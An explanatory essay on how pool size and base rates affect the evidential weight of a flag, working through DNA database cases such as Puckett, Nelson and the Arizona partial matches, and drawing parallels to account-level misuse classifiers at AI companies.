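# Does a larger screening pool weaken a flag? Coincidental matches in DNA databases and in AI misuse monitoring

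## What a flag from a large pool can and cannot show

Police laboratories search databases of DNA profiles for a match to blood or semen from a crime scene, and AI companies search their users' conversations for signs of misuse. Either search can bring someone under suspicion when nothing else has drawn attention to them. If a system scans a million accounts and flags one, would the flag be weaker evidence if the system had scanned a billion?

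A larger screening pool may seem to weaken a flag because a coincidence becomes more likely the more chances it has to occur. *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1996 report on forensic DNA, gives the example of tossing twenty fair coins. The chance that all of them land heads is roughly one in a million, but anyone who repeats the twenty tosses often enough will probably see it happen. A larger pool may also seem to strengthen a flag, because a search that flags only one person has also cleared everyone else in the pool. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (Pawitan, 2022) reports this argument from one side of a long forensic dispute, in which the statisticians Anders Stockmarr and David Balding are the best-known opponents.

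### How an innocent person comes to match

The *pool* is the set of people, accounts or texts that a search examines, and n is its size. A *flag* is a report that one member of the pool matches what the system looks for.

The *random match probability*, p, is the chance that one unrelated person or text matches a given trace by coincidence. *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025) describes the simplest way to calculate p for DNA, which is to multiply the population frequencies of the pairs of variants found at several sites in the genome. If there are six independent sites and each pair has a frequency of one in ten, p is one in a million.

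That figure covers only coincidental matches. Kaye lists two other ways in which a laboratory can report a match although the suspect did not leave the trace. The laboratory may have mislabelled or contaminated a sample, or the trace may come from a close relative, who shares far more of the suspect's DNA than a stranger does. The chance of laboratory error can be much larger than p. Kaye notes that a laboratory that made no mistakes in 100 proficiency tests might still have an error rate of almost 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, it hardly matters whether p is one in a million or one in a billion. American courts have nevertheless resisted attempts to replace p with a combined figure that includes laboratory error.

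The *false-flag probability*, q, is the chance that the system's full rule flags a given innocent member of the pool. In a DNA search, q is close to p if the laboratory is careful and the database contains no relatives of the true source. An AI classifier that flags any account whose risk score crosses a threshold may have no trace to compare accounts with, in which case p is undefined and only q applies.

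### From a match to the odds

Neither number gives the chance that the flagged person is the right one. For that one needs Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a hypothesis is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that a suspect left a DNA trace, and the rival is that an unrelated person did. If the laboratory makes no mistake, a match is certain under the first hypothesis and has probability p under the second, so the likelihood ratio is 1/p.

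Suppose a stain has a p of one in a million, and the police test one man, picked for no particular reason from a region where 10 million other men could just as well have left it. His prior odds of being the source are 1 to 10 million. He matches, which multiplies the odds by a million, so the posterior odds are 1 to 10. That is a probability of about 9% (the odds divided by one plus the odds, or 0.1/1.1). Counting the men who would match gives the same answer. Among 10 million innocent men, about ten will share the profile by coincidence, so the tested man is one of roughly eleven who could have left the stain.

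Suppose instead that the stain came from a ship with 101 men aboard, including him, and that any of them might have left it. With the same laboratory result, his prior odds of 1 to 100 become posterior odds of 10,000 to 1.

The English Court of Appeal made this point in *Regina v Doheny, Adams* (1996). The judges reasoned that a match is weak evidence against a man with a convincing alibi at the other end of England but strong evidence against a man who was near the scene, because it would seem "almost incredible" that two of the only 26 men in the United Kingdom with that profile were both near the scene.

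A prosecutor who commits the *prosecutor's fallacy* ignores the prior odds. He hears that p is one in a million and tells the jury that the defendant has only a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent. For the man from the region of 10 million, the chance that somebody else left the stain is ten in eleven. Even for the man on the ship, it is about one in 10,000, a hundred times what the prosecutor claims. The prosecutor has confused two conditional probabilities, the chance of a match given that the man is not the source and the chance that he is not the source given a match.

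People make this mistake in court. At Troy Brown's trial for sexual assault in Nevada, the state's expert put p at 1 in 3,000,000. The prosecutor got her to agree that it was "not inaccurate" to express this as the likelihood that the semen was not Brown's, and in closing told the jurors that they could be "99.999967 percent sure". The case reached the US Supreme Court as *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010). In its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court distinguished the match probability from the probability that someone else was the source, and both from the probability of innocence, since an innocent person's DNA can be at a crime scene. The state conceded the fallacy, but the Court still reversed the lower court's ruling for Brown because the match was powerful evidence even without the exaggeration.

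Defence lawyers have a fallacy of their own. Kaye imagines a metropolitan area of 3.6 million people and a p of one in a million, so three or four unrelated residents should have the profile. The fallacious argument is that the DNA does nothing to incriminate the defendant because he is just one of them. Kaye replies that the 3.6 million people are not equally likely suspects once there is other evidence against one of them. One could add that even if they were, the match would have raised the defendant's chance of being the source from one in 3.6 million to better than one in five. The National Academies also call the argument a fallacy, but they write that this kind of reasoning might apply where the suspect was found only through a search of a DNA database, and then only with respect to the other people in the database.

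### Who left this trace, and who belongs to this class?

In every example so far, the question is who left one particular trace. This is the *source question*. At most one member of the pool can be the answer, so whatever raises the odds on one candidate lowers the odds on the rest. In the model jury direction from *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, perhaps four or five men in the area could have left the semen stain, and the defendant is one of them. The jurors must decide whether they are sure that he, and not one of the others, left it.

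In 2025, OpenAI received a source question in what was then the first known federal search warrant to ask the company for user data (Pfefferkorn, 2025, *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*). The administrator of several dark-web sites that carried child sexual abuse material had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts and the replies he got. The government wanted to know which account they belonged to, among some 800 million users. Pfefferkorn thinks a false positive was highly unlikely because the warrant covered only an account that had entered a specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy responses. As far as is known, nobody calculated p for that combination, but it must be tiny.

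By contrast, a warrant for everyone who had googled a certain street address might identify an arsonist, Pfefferkorn writes, but also party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza courier. The question is the same, because there is still only one arsonist to find, but p is far larger. The same could happen with chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2026) points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that if OpenAI can locate one account from a prompt, it can presumably also list all the accounts that entered a more common one.

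Most monitoring of AI systems instead tries to determine whether an account is misusing the system. This is a *class question*: it concerns membership of a class, here misusers. Any number of accounts in the pool may belong to that class, so proof that one account belongs to a fraudster does not clear another. In April 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described how it uses classifiers, which examine what users type and what Claude answers, to help detect, investigate and ban accounts that misuse its models. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, though this figure includes bans for breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions as well as for misuse.

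DNA laboratories also face class questions, such as which samples in a batch contain a particular genotype. The answer may be none of them or several hundred. But the dispute over database searches, in which Stockmarr and Balding took opposite sides, is about the source question, so its arguments may not carry over to a system that looks for misusers.

### Base rate and precision

Answering a class question requires two more symbols: r, the number of true cases in the pool, and s, the *sensitivity*, which is the share of those cases that the system flags. The *base rate* is r divided by n. Someone who receives a flag most wants to know the system's *precision*, the share of its flags that are true.

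Kaye uses the example of a genotype test with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 99%, specificity being the share of negative samples that the test correctly passes over. The false-flag probability q is therefore 1%. In a batch of 10,000 samples, of which 100 contain the genotype, the test flags 96 of those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 that lack it, so its precision is 49%. If only ten of the 10,000 samples contain the genotype, the same test flags nine or ten of them along with about 100 others, and the lower base rate reduces precision to 9%.

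When true cases are rare, the general formula is

precision = rs / (rs + nq)

where rs is the expected number of true flags and nq the expected number of false ones. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring of language models, scores monitors with the exact version, which replaces r and n with the base rate and q with one minus the specificity. It is Bayes' rule over again. The prior odds that a random member of the pool is a true case are about r to n, the likelihood ratio of a flag is s/q, and their product, rs to nq, gives the posterior odds.

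This lets us calculate the strength of a single flag from a published precision and base rate. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models detect academic citations to works that do not exist. When 2% of the references are fabricated, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reaches a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 entries it flags are genuine. A flag from this checker moves the odds of fabrication from 1 to 49 to 1 to 24, which only about doubles them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash catches a smaller share of the fabricated references but raises far fewer false alarms, and its precision of 9.3% implies a likelihood ratio of about five. Two DeepSeek models catch at least 89% of the fabrications but still fall below 3% precision. Stronger models have since replaced these, which date from 2025, but the comparison shows why a high detection rate is a poor guide to the strength of a flag unless it is divided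 by the false-flag probability.

The base rate in such calculations is often close to a guess. For fabricated references, *HALLMARK* cites a count by the detection company GPTZero, which found them in 53 of 4,841 papers, or about 1%, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The share of individual references that are fabricated must be well below that, since a paper has dozens of references and may contain only one fabricated one. Operators who look for misuse have the same problem. They have no record of which accounts their systems missed, so r stays unknown. They can still estimate precision directly by having people investigate a random sample of the flags, provided that the investigators can recognize a true case.

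## A DNA database hit: the Puckett case and the Stockmarr–Balding dispute

In December 1972, a man killed Diana Sylvester, a 22-year-old nurse, in her San Francisco apartment. Her landlady came face to face with him, but the police charged no one at the time. In 2003 they reopened the case and found a slide with sperm from the attacker. They searched California's database, which then held the DNA profiles of 338,000 convicted sex offenders and violent criminals. The only match was John Puckett, an ailing man of about seventy who had not been a suspect in 1972.

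At Puckett's trial in early 2008, the jury heard that a random person had a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching. Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010), drawing on earlier reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says that a search of that database had a one-in-three chance of producing a coincidental match. The judge called this figure "essentially irrelevant" and did not let the defence mention it to the jury or reveal that the police had found Puckett through a database. When the jurors asked how he had become a person of interest, the judge urged them not to speculate. They convicted him of first-degree murder. One of them later said that the one-in-three figure "would have changed a lot of things".

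Apart from the DNA, the prosecution relied mainly on Puckett's record. In 1977 a court had convicted him of raping two women and sexually assaulting a third, and all three testified. But none of the 26 fingerprints from Sylvester's apartment was his, and the police could not place him in the neighbourhood on the day of the murder. The judge also did not let the jury hear about Robert Baker, the lead suspect in 1972. Baker had escaped from a mental hospital, and two weeks before the murder he had sexually assaulted a woman four blocks away. The police had found a blood-spattered parking ticket in his van, and the blood was of Sylvester's type.

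### Checking the two figures

The 1 in 1.1 million is the random match probability, p. It is high for DNA evidence because the sample had deteriorated. Analysts at the time ideally compared 13 sites in the genome, and a coincidental match at all 13 often has a probability of about one in a quadrillion. The laboratory could identify only five and a half sites in this sample. California required at least seven for a search, so the laboratory also used inconclusive readings, one of which had three possible interpretations. If the search would have accepted any of the three and the quoted p covers only one, the false-flag probability q was higher than 1 in 1.1 million. Nobody could check the readings because the testing had used up the sample.

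The one-in-three figure comes from multiplying p by the size of the database, which gives 338,000 / 1.1 million = 0.31. This is the expected number of coincidental matches if nobody in the database left the sperm. The chance of at least one such match is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or 26%, which is closer to one in four. It is lower than 0.31 because some searches would produce two or more matches.

Even that figure is probably too high. The National Academies suggested in 1996 that analysts count only the relevant part of a database, such as the men in it when the trace is semen. California's database presumably also held men who were small children in 1972, or not yet born. If one of them had matched, the police would have known at once that it was a coincidence. Something similar happened in Chicago in 2004, when skin cells from a burglary matched Diane Myers at six sites, but she had been in jail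 when the burglary took place. If only a third of the Californian profiles belonged to men of a suitable age, the expected number of coincidental matches that could have misled anyone falls to about 0.1.

The one-in-three figure is the chance that the search would have matched someone if the killer was not in the database. Washington Monthly describes it as the actual chance of a false match, which is easy to misread as the probability that Puckett was innocent. Neither figure is that probability. Estimating it also requires knowing how likely it was that the killer was in the database.

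The prosecutor also told the jury that California had 18 million residents in 1972, about half of them men, so only eight or nine men in the state could have left the sperm, and Puckett was one of them. The arithmetic is correct, but it means that if nothing else distinguished those men, Puckett's chance of being the source would be about 11%. The prosecutor still argued in closing that the DNA evidence pointed to "the defendant and no one else".

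### Two rules from the National Research Council

Statisticians had been arguing about such cases for sixteen years by then. In 1992 the US National Research Council recommended that after a database match, the laboratory should test further sites in the genome, and the jury should hear the match probability for those sites only. The search would then serve the same purpose as an anonymous tip, giving the police a suspect to test at the new sites. The size of the database would not matter, because the sites used in the search would not count as evidence.

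This rule discards real evidence. As the National Academies acknowledged four years later, a search on only a few sites produces many suspects, but a search on many sites leaves few for calculating the match probability presented in court. A small or damaged sample may not have enough sites for both. The laboratory in Puckett's case needed every site it could read for the search and had no sample left afterwards, so under the 1992 rule the jury would have heard no match probability.

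The Council's second report, in 1996, proposed multiplying p by n. It starts from the hypothesis that neither the source of the trace nor a close relative is in the database. Each of the n profiles then has a probability p of matching by coincidence, so the chance of at least one match is at most np. With 1,000 profiles and a p of one in a million, that chance is at most one in a thousand. The report reasons that a match would be so unlikely under this hypothesis that one should reject the hypothesis and conclude that the source is in the database.

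This is the logic of a significance test, in which a researcher rejects a hypothesis if the data would be improbable were it true, commonly using a threshold of 5% or 1%. Puckett's np of 31% is far above both, so on this logic the match did not justify rejecting the hypothesis that the killer was outside the database. But failing to reject a hypothesis does not show that it is probable, and a significance test does not account for how plausible the hypothesis was before the search.

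### "The database is not on trial"

Balding and Donnelly made the best-known attack on such adjustments in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search* (1996). They argued that a match from a database search is slightly stronger evidence than a match with someone the police already suspected. In both cases the suspect's profile matches the trace, but the database search also rules out many other people as its source.

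They mainly argued against what they called the "reduction argument", the claim that searching n profiles weakens the evidence by a factor of about n. They imagined a database of everyone on earth. If exactly one person in it matches, and the laboratory has made no error, that person must be the source. But such a search is bound to find a match, so anyone who discounts a match because the search was likely to produce one would have to call this conclusive evidence worthless.

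Balding and Donnelly also imagined a suspect whom the police find by ordinary means and whose DNA matches. A defence lawyer insists that the police check the databases for anyone else with the same profile. They find nobody, and the lawyer then argues that the case has become far weaker because the police have compared so many profiles. In another example, two trials differ in the order of events. In the first, a shaky eyewitness leads the police to a man, and a DNA test then matches. In the second, a database search leads them to the man, and the shaky eyewitness turns up later. The two juries have the same evidence, and Balding and Donnelly saw no reason for them to weigh it differently.

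They wrote that a court tries one person and that the people in the database "are not collectively on trial". A legal treatise later shortened this to say that the database is not on trial. On this view, no court has to decide how likely it was that someone in the database would match.

Balding and Donnelly conceded that a suspect found through a database search may be less likely to be guilty, because there is often little other evidence against him and sometimes evidence in his favour. Donnelly and Friedman built on this in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence* (1999), distinguishing a "confirmation case", in which other evidence has already made someone a suspect before the DNA test, from a "trawl case", in which the match itself makes him one. They regarded the two as ends of a continuum, since the police may have anything from no other evidence to a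 great deal. They thought the 1996 rule would make experts drastically understate the strength of the DNA evidence, and that lawyers could address any weakness in the rest of the case through ordinary argument before the jury.

The Danish statistician Anders Stockmarr defended division by n in *Likelihood ratios for evaluating DNA evidence*, a 1999 article in *Biometrics*. Balding and Donnelly had accused their opponents of abandoning the likelihood ratio, the accepted measure of evidence. Stockmarr's article mattered because it used a likelihood ratio and still reached a result close to the 1996 rule. Two rounds of letters followed in the journal. In *The DNA database search controversy* (2002), Balding replied that Stockmarr and the 1996 report were both wrong, and that their views conflicted with those of many statisticians in the field.

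### Two likelihood ratios, one set of odds

Stockmarr and Balding were comparing different hypotheses. Slooten and Meester work through both comparisons in *Forensic identification* (2017). The simplest version needs only p, n and the *coverage*, D, which is the probability, before the search, that the source of the trace is in the database. We assume that the laboratory makes no errors, the database contains no relatives of the source, and the search finds exactly one match.

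Stockmarr compared "the source is in the database" with "the source is not in the database".

If the source is in the database, he is certain to match. The probability that the search finds exactly one match is then (1 − p)^(n−1), the probability that none of the other n − 1 people matches by coincidence.

If the source is not in the database, a single hit requires exactly one of the n innocent people to match by coincidence. Any of the n could be that person, so the probability is np(1 − p)^(n−1).

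Dividing the first probability by the second gives

Stockmarr's likelihood ratio = 1/(np)

The prior odds that the source is in the database are D/(1 − D). Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives

posterior odds = D / ((1 − D)np)

These are the odds that the source is in the database. The search excluded everyone in it except the man who matched, so the source is in the database only if he is the source. The posterior odds are therefore also the odds that he is the source.

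Balding compared "this man is the source" with "this man is not the source". Suppose that everyone in the database was equally likely to be the source before the search, so that his prior probability was D/n.

If he is the source, he matches for certain, and the others all fail to match with probability (1 − p)^(n−1), as before.

If he is not the source, there are two possibilities. If another person in the database is the source, that person would have matched, and the search could not have turned out as it did. If the source is outside the database, our man matched by coincidence and the others did not, which has a probability of p(1 − p)^(n−1). Given that he is not the source, the probability that the source is outside the database is (1 − D)/(1 − D/n). It follows that

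Balding's likelihood ratio = (1/p) × (1 − D/n)/(1 − D)

This is larger than 1/p because the search has ruled out the other people in the database. When coverage is 7%, it exceeds 1/p by about 7%. When coverage is 50%, it is about twice 1/p, so "slightly stronger" no longer describes it well.

The prior odds on this one man are (D/n)/(1 − D/n). Multiplying them by Balding's ratio gives D/((1 − D)np), the same odds as Stockmarr's method. The factor n enters through the likelihood ratio in Stockmarr's method and through the prior odds in Balding's. The table shows both calculations for Puckett, assuming the killer had an even chance of being in the database.

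| | Stockmarr | Balding |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The source is in the database | Puckett is the source |
| Prior odds | 1 to 1 | 1 to 676,000 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.25 | 2.2 million |
| Posterior odds | 3.25 to 1 | 3.25 to 1 |

Balding and Donnelly noticed in 1996 that if everyone in the database is equally likely to be the source, the likelihood ratio for Stockmarr's pair of hypotheses is smaller than theirs by a factor of n. They dismissed that pair as irrelevant to a court. The derivation shows that it is relevant, because once there is a single match the two questions have the same answer. It also shows that the reduction argument is wrong to divide by n because of the search if it also starts from the tiny prior odds on one man, since that counts the size of the database twice.

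Stockmarr's method also works for a database of everyone on earth, as long as one includes the prior odds. The database's coverage, D, is 1, so the prior odds D/(1 − D) are infinite, and so are the posterior odds, whatever the value of np. The example shows that 1/(np) alone does not measure the full strength of the case against the man.

In a real case the people in a database are not equally likely suspects. Let a be the prior probability that the man who matched is the source, given everything known about him except the DNA result. Slooten and Meester show that the posterior odds are then

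posterior odds = a / ((1 − D)p)

The formula no longer contains the size of the database, which matters only through its effect on D, and on a when nothing sets the man apart from the others. Stockmarr's ratio also changes, to a/(Dp), where a/D is the man's share of the coverage. If only the search picked him out, that share is 1/n and the ratio is 1/(np). If he was the prime suspect all along, the share is close to 1 and the ratio is close to 1/p. So the cunning lawyer's extra search does not weaken the case against his client, even by Stockmarr's method.

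### How likely was Puckett to be the source?

If there is an even chance that the killer was in the database, the odds that he was Puckett are about 3 to 1, a probability of 76%. One argument for that assumption is that a man who commits such a crime is likely to commit others and end up in prison.

A more sceptical starting point is that 5 million men, including the 338,000 people in the database, were equally likely to have committed the crime. The database then covers only 6.8% of the possible culprits. The search cleared everyone in it except Puckett, but about four of the 4.66 million men outside it would match by coincidence. The odds that Puckett was guilty are therefore about 1 to 4, a probability of 19%.

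So the same DNA result makes him probably guilty or probably innocent, depending on an assumption for which the jury heard no figure. Coverage would have to be about 97% for the DNA alone to bring the odds of guilt to 99 to 1. The one in three that the defence wanted to present would equal his chance of innocence only if coverage were about 40%.

The case against Puckett then depends heavily on the other evidence. He was a man, an adult in 1972 and a convicted rapist. If these facts made him ten times as likely a suspect as the average person in the database, and coverage stayed at 50%, the odds would rise to about 32 to 1. If they made him ten times as likely a suspect as each of the other 5 million men, the odds would rise to a little over 2 to 1. The factor of ten is only illustrative, and jurors who heard the three women testify may well have chosen a larger one.

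Evidence about Baker, by contrast, lowers the odds that Puckett was the killer. Baker died in 1978, long before police forces collected DNA profiles, so any suspicion of him is a reason to think the killer was outside the database. A juror who considered Baker as likely a killer as all 5 million other men together would have to halve the coverage, to 3.4%. The odds on Puckett, before any adjustment for his record, would then fall from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 9. The judge excluded this evidence, although it bears directly on how to interpret the DNA match.

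### What happens when the database grows

In the formula D/((1 − D)np), a larger database raises n, which lowers the odds on a single match, but it usually raises coverage as well. The odds improve only if D/(1 − D) grows by a larger factor than n. Three ways of enlarging a database each affect the odds differently.

**A random sample of the population.** Suppose that the source is equally likely to be any of N people, and that the database contains a random n of them. Then D = n/N, and the formula reduces to

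posterior odds = 1/((N − n)p)

The odds rise as the database grows, because each additional person the search clears is one fewer who could have matched by coincidence. The rise is slow at first. With Puckett's p and 5 million men, a database of 1 million gives odds of 0.28 to 1, only slightly higher than the 0.24 to 1 from a database of 338,000. At 4 million the odds are slightly better than even, and at 4.9 million they are 11 to 1.

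**New entries who could not be the source.** If the database grows but coverage stays the same, each new entry adds only a chance of a coincidental match. The odds that a matching person is the source are then inversely proportional to n. With coverage fixed at 50%, a tenfold increase in the Californian database would change the odds on a match like Puckett's from 3 to 1 in favour to 3 to 1 against. This assumes that investigators cannot tell from other information that the new entries are innocent.

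Real databases lie in between, because the police start with convicted offenders and later add people who are less likely to have committed the crime. Slooten and Meester give an example with a p of one in 10 million. A database of 100,000 convicted people has a coverage of 20%, and a single match has odds of 25 to 1. Raising coverage to 50% takes 2 million profiles, and the odds on a single match drop to 5 to 1.

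The larger database in this example still solves more crimes. Their figures imply that 100 searches of the smaller database yield about 20 single matches with the right person and one with the wrong person, while 100 searches of the larger database yield about 41 with the right person and eight with the wrong person. The larger database therefore leads to the right suspect about twice as often, but it also leads to an innocent one eight to ten times as often.

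They also consider a database in which coverage is the square root of the share of the population it contains, D = √(n/N). A database with 10% of the population then has a 32% chance of containing the source. Substituting this into the formula gives

posterior odds = 1/(Np × D(1 − D))

The odds are lowest when D is one half, because D(1 − D) is then at its largest. This happens when the database contains a quarter of the population. For 20 million people and a p of one in 100 million, a single match has odds of 105 to 1 with 50,000 profiles, 55 to 1 with 200,000, and 20 to 1 with 5 million. The odds then rise to 24 to 1 when the database contains half the population.

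So far, the comparison has been between searches of different databases, each producing one match. Extending a search after one man has already matched is different. If the extended search clears everyone else it covers, the odds that he is the source can only rise, because a and p stay the same and the chance that the source is outside the database falls. Slooten and Meester make both points, and keeping them separate makes the forensic dispute much less puzzling. Balding and Donnelly were right that clearing more people strengthens the case against a given man, but it does not follow that a hit from a bigger database is better evidence than a hit from a smaller one.

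A poor sample can match several people in a large enough database. Pawitan reports that by April 2021 the FBI's national database held more than 14 million profiles of convicted people and more than 4 million of people who had been arrested. A profile like the one in the Sylvester case would be expected to match about 16 of those 18 million by coincidence. If 16 people match and are otherwise equally suspect, the odds on each are at best 1 to 15, because there are 15 others.

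### Which number should the jury hear?

Later statisticians settled the mathematics but not the choice of what to report. Meester and Sjerps, in *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy and the two-stain problem* (2003), argued that likelihood ratios cause fundamental difficulties here and that focusing on the posterior odds avoids them. Storvik and Egeland, in *The DNA database search controversy revisited* (2006), traced the conflict to two schools of statistics. They showed that np is approximately the result of a significance test and proposed a different test whose result is directly related to the posterior odds. They concluded that np should not be used as a measure of evidence. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) proposes that Stockmarr and Balding are each right under different conditions.

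By convention, an expert witness reports a likelihood ratio and leaves the prior odds to the court. Posterior odds would be simpler for the jury, but they depend on the prior odds, so jurors are supposed to combine the ratio with the other evidence themselves. This division of labour works badly in a database case. Balding's exact ratio in the derivation contains D, which is a prior probability. Balding and Donnelly's remedy was to report plain 1/p, which is slightly favourable to the defendant. Stockmarr's 1/(np) contains no prior probability in the simple case, but jurors can use it only if they have some idea how likely the source was to be in the database.

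Jurors may not even know there was a database. Balding and Donnelly pointed out that a court may exclude any mention of it, because a suspect's presence in a database of offenders reveals that he has a criminal record. That is a reasonable objection to 1/(np) in many trials, but it had little force in Puckett's, where the jury heard about his record from his victims.

Meester and Slooten, in *DNA database matches* (2020), accept that the two ratios are mathematically equivalent but recommend different ones for different searches. They advise experts to consider what question the investigators asked and which ratio comes closer to the posterior odds, given the information in the case. 1/p will often be closer if the police already strongly suspected the man, and 1/(np) if they had no suspect and the database had a fair chance of containing the source.

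By that standard, Puckett's jury heard the wrong number. Suppose a juror takes whatever ratio the expert reports as the odds of guilt. If there was an even chance that the killer was in the database, Stockmarr's ratio of 3.25 would be exactly the odds of guilt on the DNA evidence alone. If the killer was equally likely to be any of 5 million men, it would be about 14 times too high. The ratio of 1.1 million would be more than 300,000 times too high in the first case and more than 4 million times too high in the second. A juror who calculates the odds properly can start from either ratio, but few jurors will do that calculation.

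An expert can also present the evidence without a ratio by estimating how many other men would match, as English judges do in the model direction from the *Doheny* case. The prosecutor's figure of eight or nine men in California was an estimate of this kind. It may have had little effect because the jurors did not know that the match was the reason Puckett was on trial.

Four months after the verdict, the Supreme Court of California ruled in *People v. Nelson* (2008) on what juries may hear in such cases. A search of about 184,000 profiles had linked Dennis Nelson to the 1976 rape and murder of Ollie George, a 19-year-old student. The laboratory compared 15 sites and put p at one in 930 sextillion (a sextillion has 21 zeros) for the population group most favourable to him. Nelson argued that this figure was misleading after a search of so many profiles.

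The court considered four methods: reporting p, the Council's 1992 and 1996 rules, and Balding and Donnelly's approach. Following an earlier decision in the District of Columbia, it held that experts disagreed only about which question was most useful to answer, not about the accuracy of the calculations. p shows how rare the profile is, np shows how likely the search was to produce a match, and Balding and Donnelly's calculation addresses the probability that the person who matched is the source. Relevance is for judges to decide, and the court quoted the treatise's line that the database is not on trial and held that a profile's rarity remains relevant however the police found the suspect.

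The choice of method made no practical difference in Nelson's case. Multiplying p by 184,000 still gives about one in 5 quintillion (5 × 10¹⁸). Even if there had been only a one-in-a-million chance that the source was in the database, the odds that Nelson was the source would be about 5 trillion to 1, leaving aside laboratory error. When np is far below 1, as it was here, a search is unlikely to produce even one false match. In this *sparse regime*, almost any reasonable prior leads to the same conclusion.

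The court's reasoning is less secure when p is not so small. The court wrote that the rarity of the profile helps a jury judge "how likely it is that someone other than defendant was the source". That is true only if the jury also considers how many other people might have left the trace and the evidence against each of them. A jury can safely ignore those factors when p is one in 930 sextillion, because no other person on earth is likely to match. But when p is 1 in 1.1 million, several other men in California alone would match, and ignoring them is the prosecutor's fallacy.

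The judges wrote in a footnote that their ruling did not prevent a court from also admitting np, which might be useful where the database was large enough and the match probability less extreme. Puckett's case fits that description, with an np of 0.31 compared with one in 5 quintillion in Nelson's case. When Washington Monthly published its account in 2010, Puckett was serving a life sentence and his appeal was pending.

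## Comparing every record with every other: Arizona's DNA pairs and linked AI accounts

The police who found Puckett compared one trace with 338,000 profiles. Comparing all the profiles in a database with each other turns up far more coincidences. In 2001, Kathryn Troyer, an analyst at Arizona's state crime laboratory, was testing the offender database, which held about 65,000 people, when she noticed two men who matched at nine of the usual 13 sites, or *loci*. One man was white and the other black, so they were unlikely to be close relatives. Troyer presented the pair on a conference poster. Andersen, Curran and Tvedebrink (2025), in *Empirical testing of DNA match probabilities*, quote the poster's estimates of the shared profile's frequency as 1 in 754 million among white people and 1 in 561 billion among African Americans.

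Three years later Bicka Barlow, a defence lawyer in San Francisco, found a description of the poster. A database search had linked her client to a rape and murder from 20 years earlier through a match at nine loci, and the prosecutor put the odds of a coincidence at 1 in 108 trillion. At Barlow's request, a judge ordered Arizona to hand over a count of all matching pairs among its 65,493 profiles. Of these pairs, 122 matched at exactly nine loci, 20 at ten, one at eleven and one at twelve. The last two pairs turned out to be relatives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI resists scrutiny of ‘matches’* (2008).

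The counts alarmed critics because the FBI had treated some rare profiles as practically unique since 2000, and some laboratories had stopped telling jurors that a coincidental match was possible. Barlow argued in court that the official statistics might be wrong "by orders of magnitude". The mathematician Keith Devlin pointed out that about one in 228 profiles matched another at nine or more loci, and added, "Scary isn't it?" The head of the FBI's database unit called the findings "misleading" and "meaningless" and urged other states to resist similar searches.

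### Two billion comparisons

Andersen and colleagues explain that the critics' calculation uses the wrong number of comparisons and the wrong probability. The critics reasoned that if a profile has a probability of 1 in 754 million and the database holds 65,493 people, the expected number of matches is about 1/11,500.

Any two people in the database could have produced Troyer's match, because she had not searched for a particular profile. A database of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, since each person can be paired with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. For Arizona that is 2,144,633,778 pairs. The same arithmetic explains the birthday problem. A given stranger has a 1 in 365 chance of sharing your birthday, but a group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair shares a birthday is slightly over half.

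The probability was wrong because the nine loci could be any nine of the 13. There are 715 ways to choose them, and each gives a pair another chance to match. *Arizona DNA Database Matches* (Brenner, 2007) estimates that two unrelated people match at a typical locus with a probability of 1 in 13.66. The probability that they match at nine specified loci and differ at the other four is then about 1 in 22 billion. Multiplying by 715 raises this to about 1 in 31 million, so about 68 of the 2.1 billion pairs should match. Devlin had confused the number of people with the number of pairs.

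In *Can simple population genetic models reconcile partial match frequencies*, Mueller (2008) replaced the typical locus with simulated databases that had the ethnic mix of Arizona's prisons. The table compares both predictions for unrelated people with the actual counts.

| Matching loci | Pairs found | Brenner's prediction | Mueller's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 122 | 68 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
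| 11 | 1 | 0.05 | not given |
| 12 | 1 | 0.0006 | not given |

Coincidence explains most of the nine-locus matches but few of those at ten loci or more.

### Brothers in the database

Relatives are the most likely explanation for the rest. Weir (2007), in *The Rarity of DNA Profiles*, calculated that full siblings have a 34% to 50% chance of matching at a single locus, depending on the locus. If 40% is typical, about one sibling pair in 150 would match at exactly ten loci. If the database contained 2,000 sibling pairs, they would produce about 13 ten-locus matches, several times as many as the billions of unrelated pairs combined.

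Weir also calculated how likely a pair like Troyer's was. If every profile had the 1 in 754 million probability of the one on her poster, a database of Arizona's size would still have a 94% chance of containing at least one matching pair. He then used a genetic model that allows for shared ancestry within a population, and set that ancestry deliberately high. The model predicted 163 pairs with the same pattern as Troyer's: a full match at nine loci, one shared variant at three others, and none at the last.

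Weir had not examined the Arizona data, and his model does not fit them closely. It correctly predicts 20 ten-locus matches, but it predicts 538 nine-locus matches, more than four times the actual count. Mueller thought the most likely reason was that Weir's calculation treats any two people in the database as members of the same subpopulation, which overstates their similarity.

Mueller's own simulations came closer to Arizona's counts when they included both siblings and a modest amount of shared ancestry, but only with roughly 1,000 to 3,000 sibling pairs. Including parents and children made little difference. Even under the best of these models, counts at least as far from the predictions as Arizona's had only a 9–12% probability. Mueller suggested testing the explanation by sampling a few hundred people from the database and checking whether 3–9% of them had a sibling in it.

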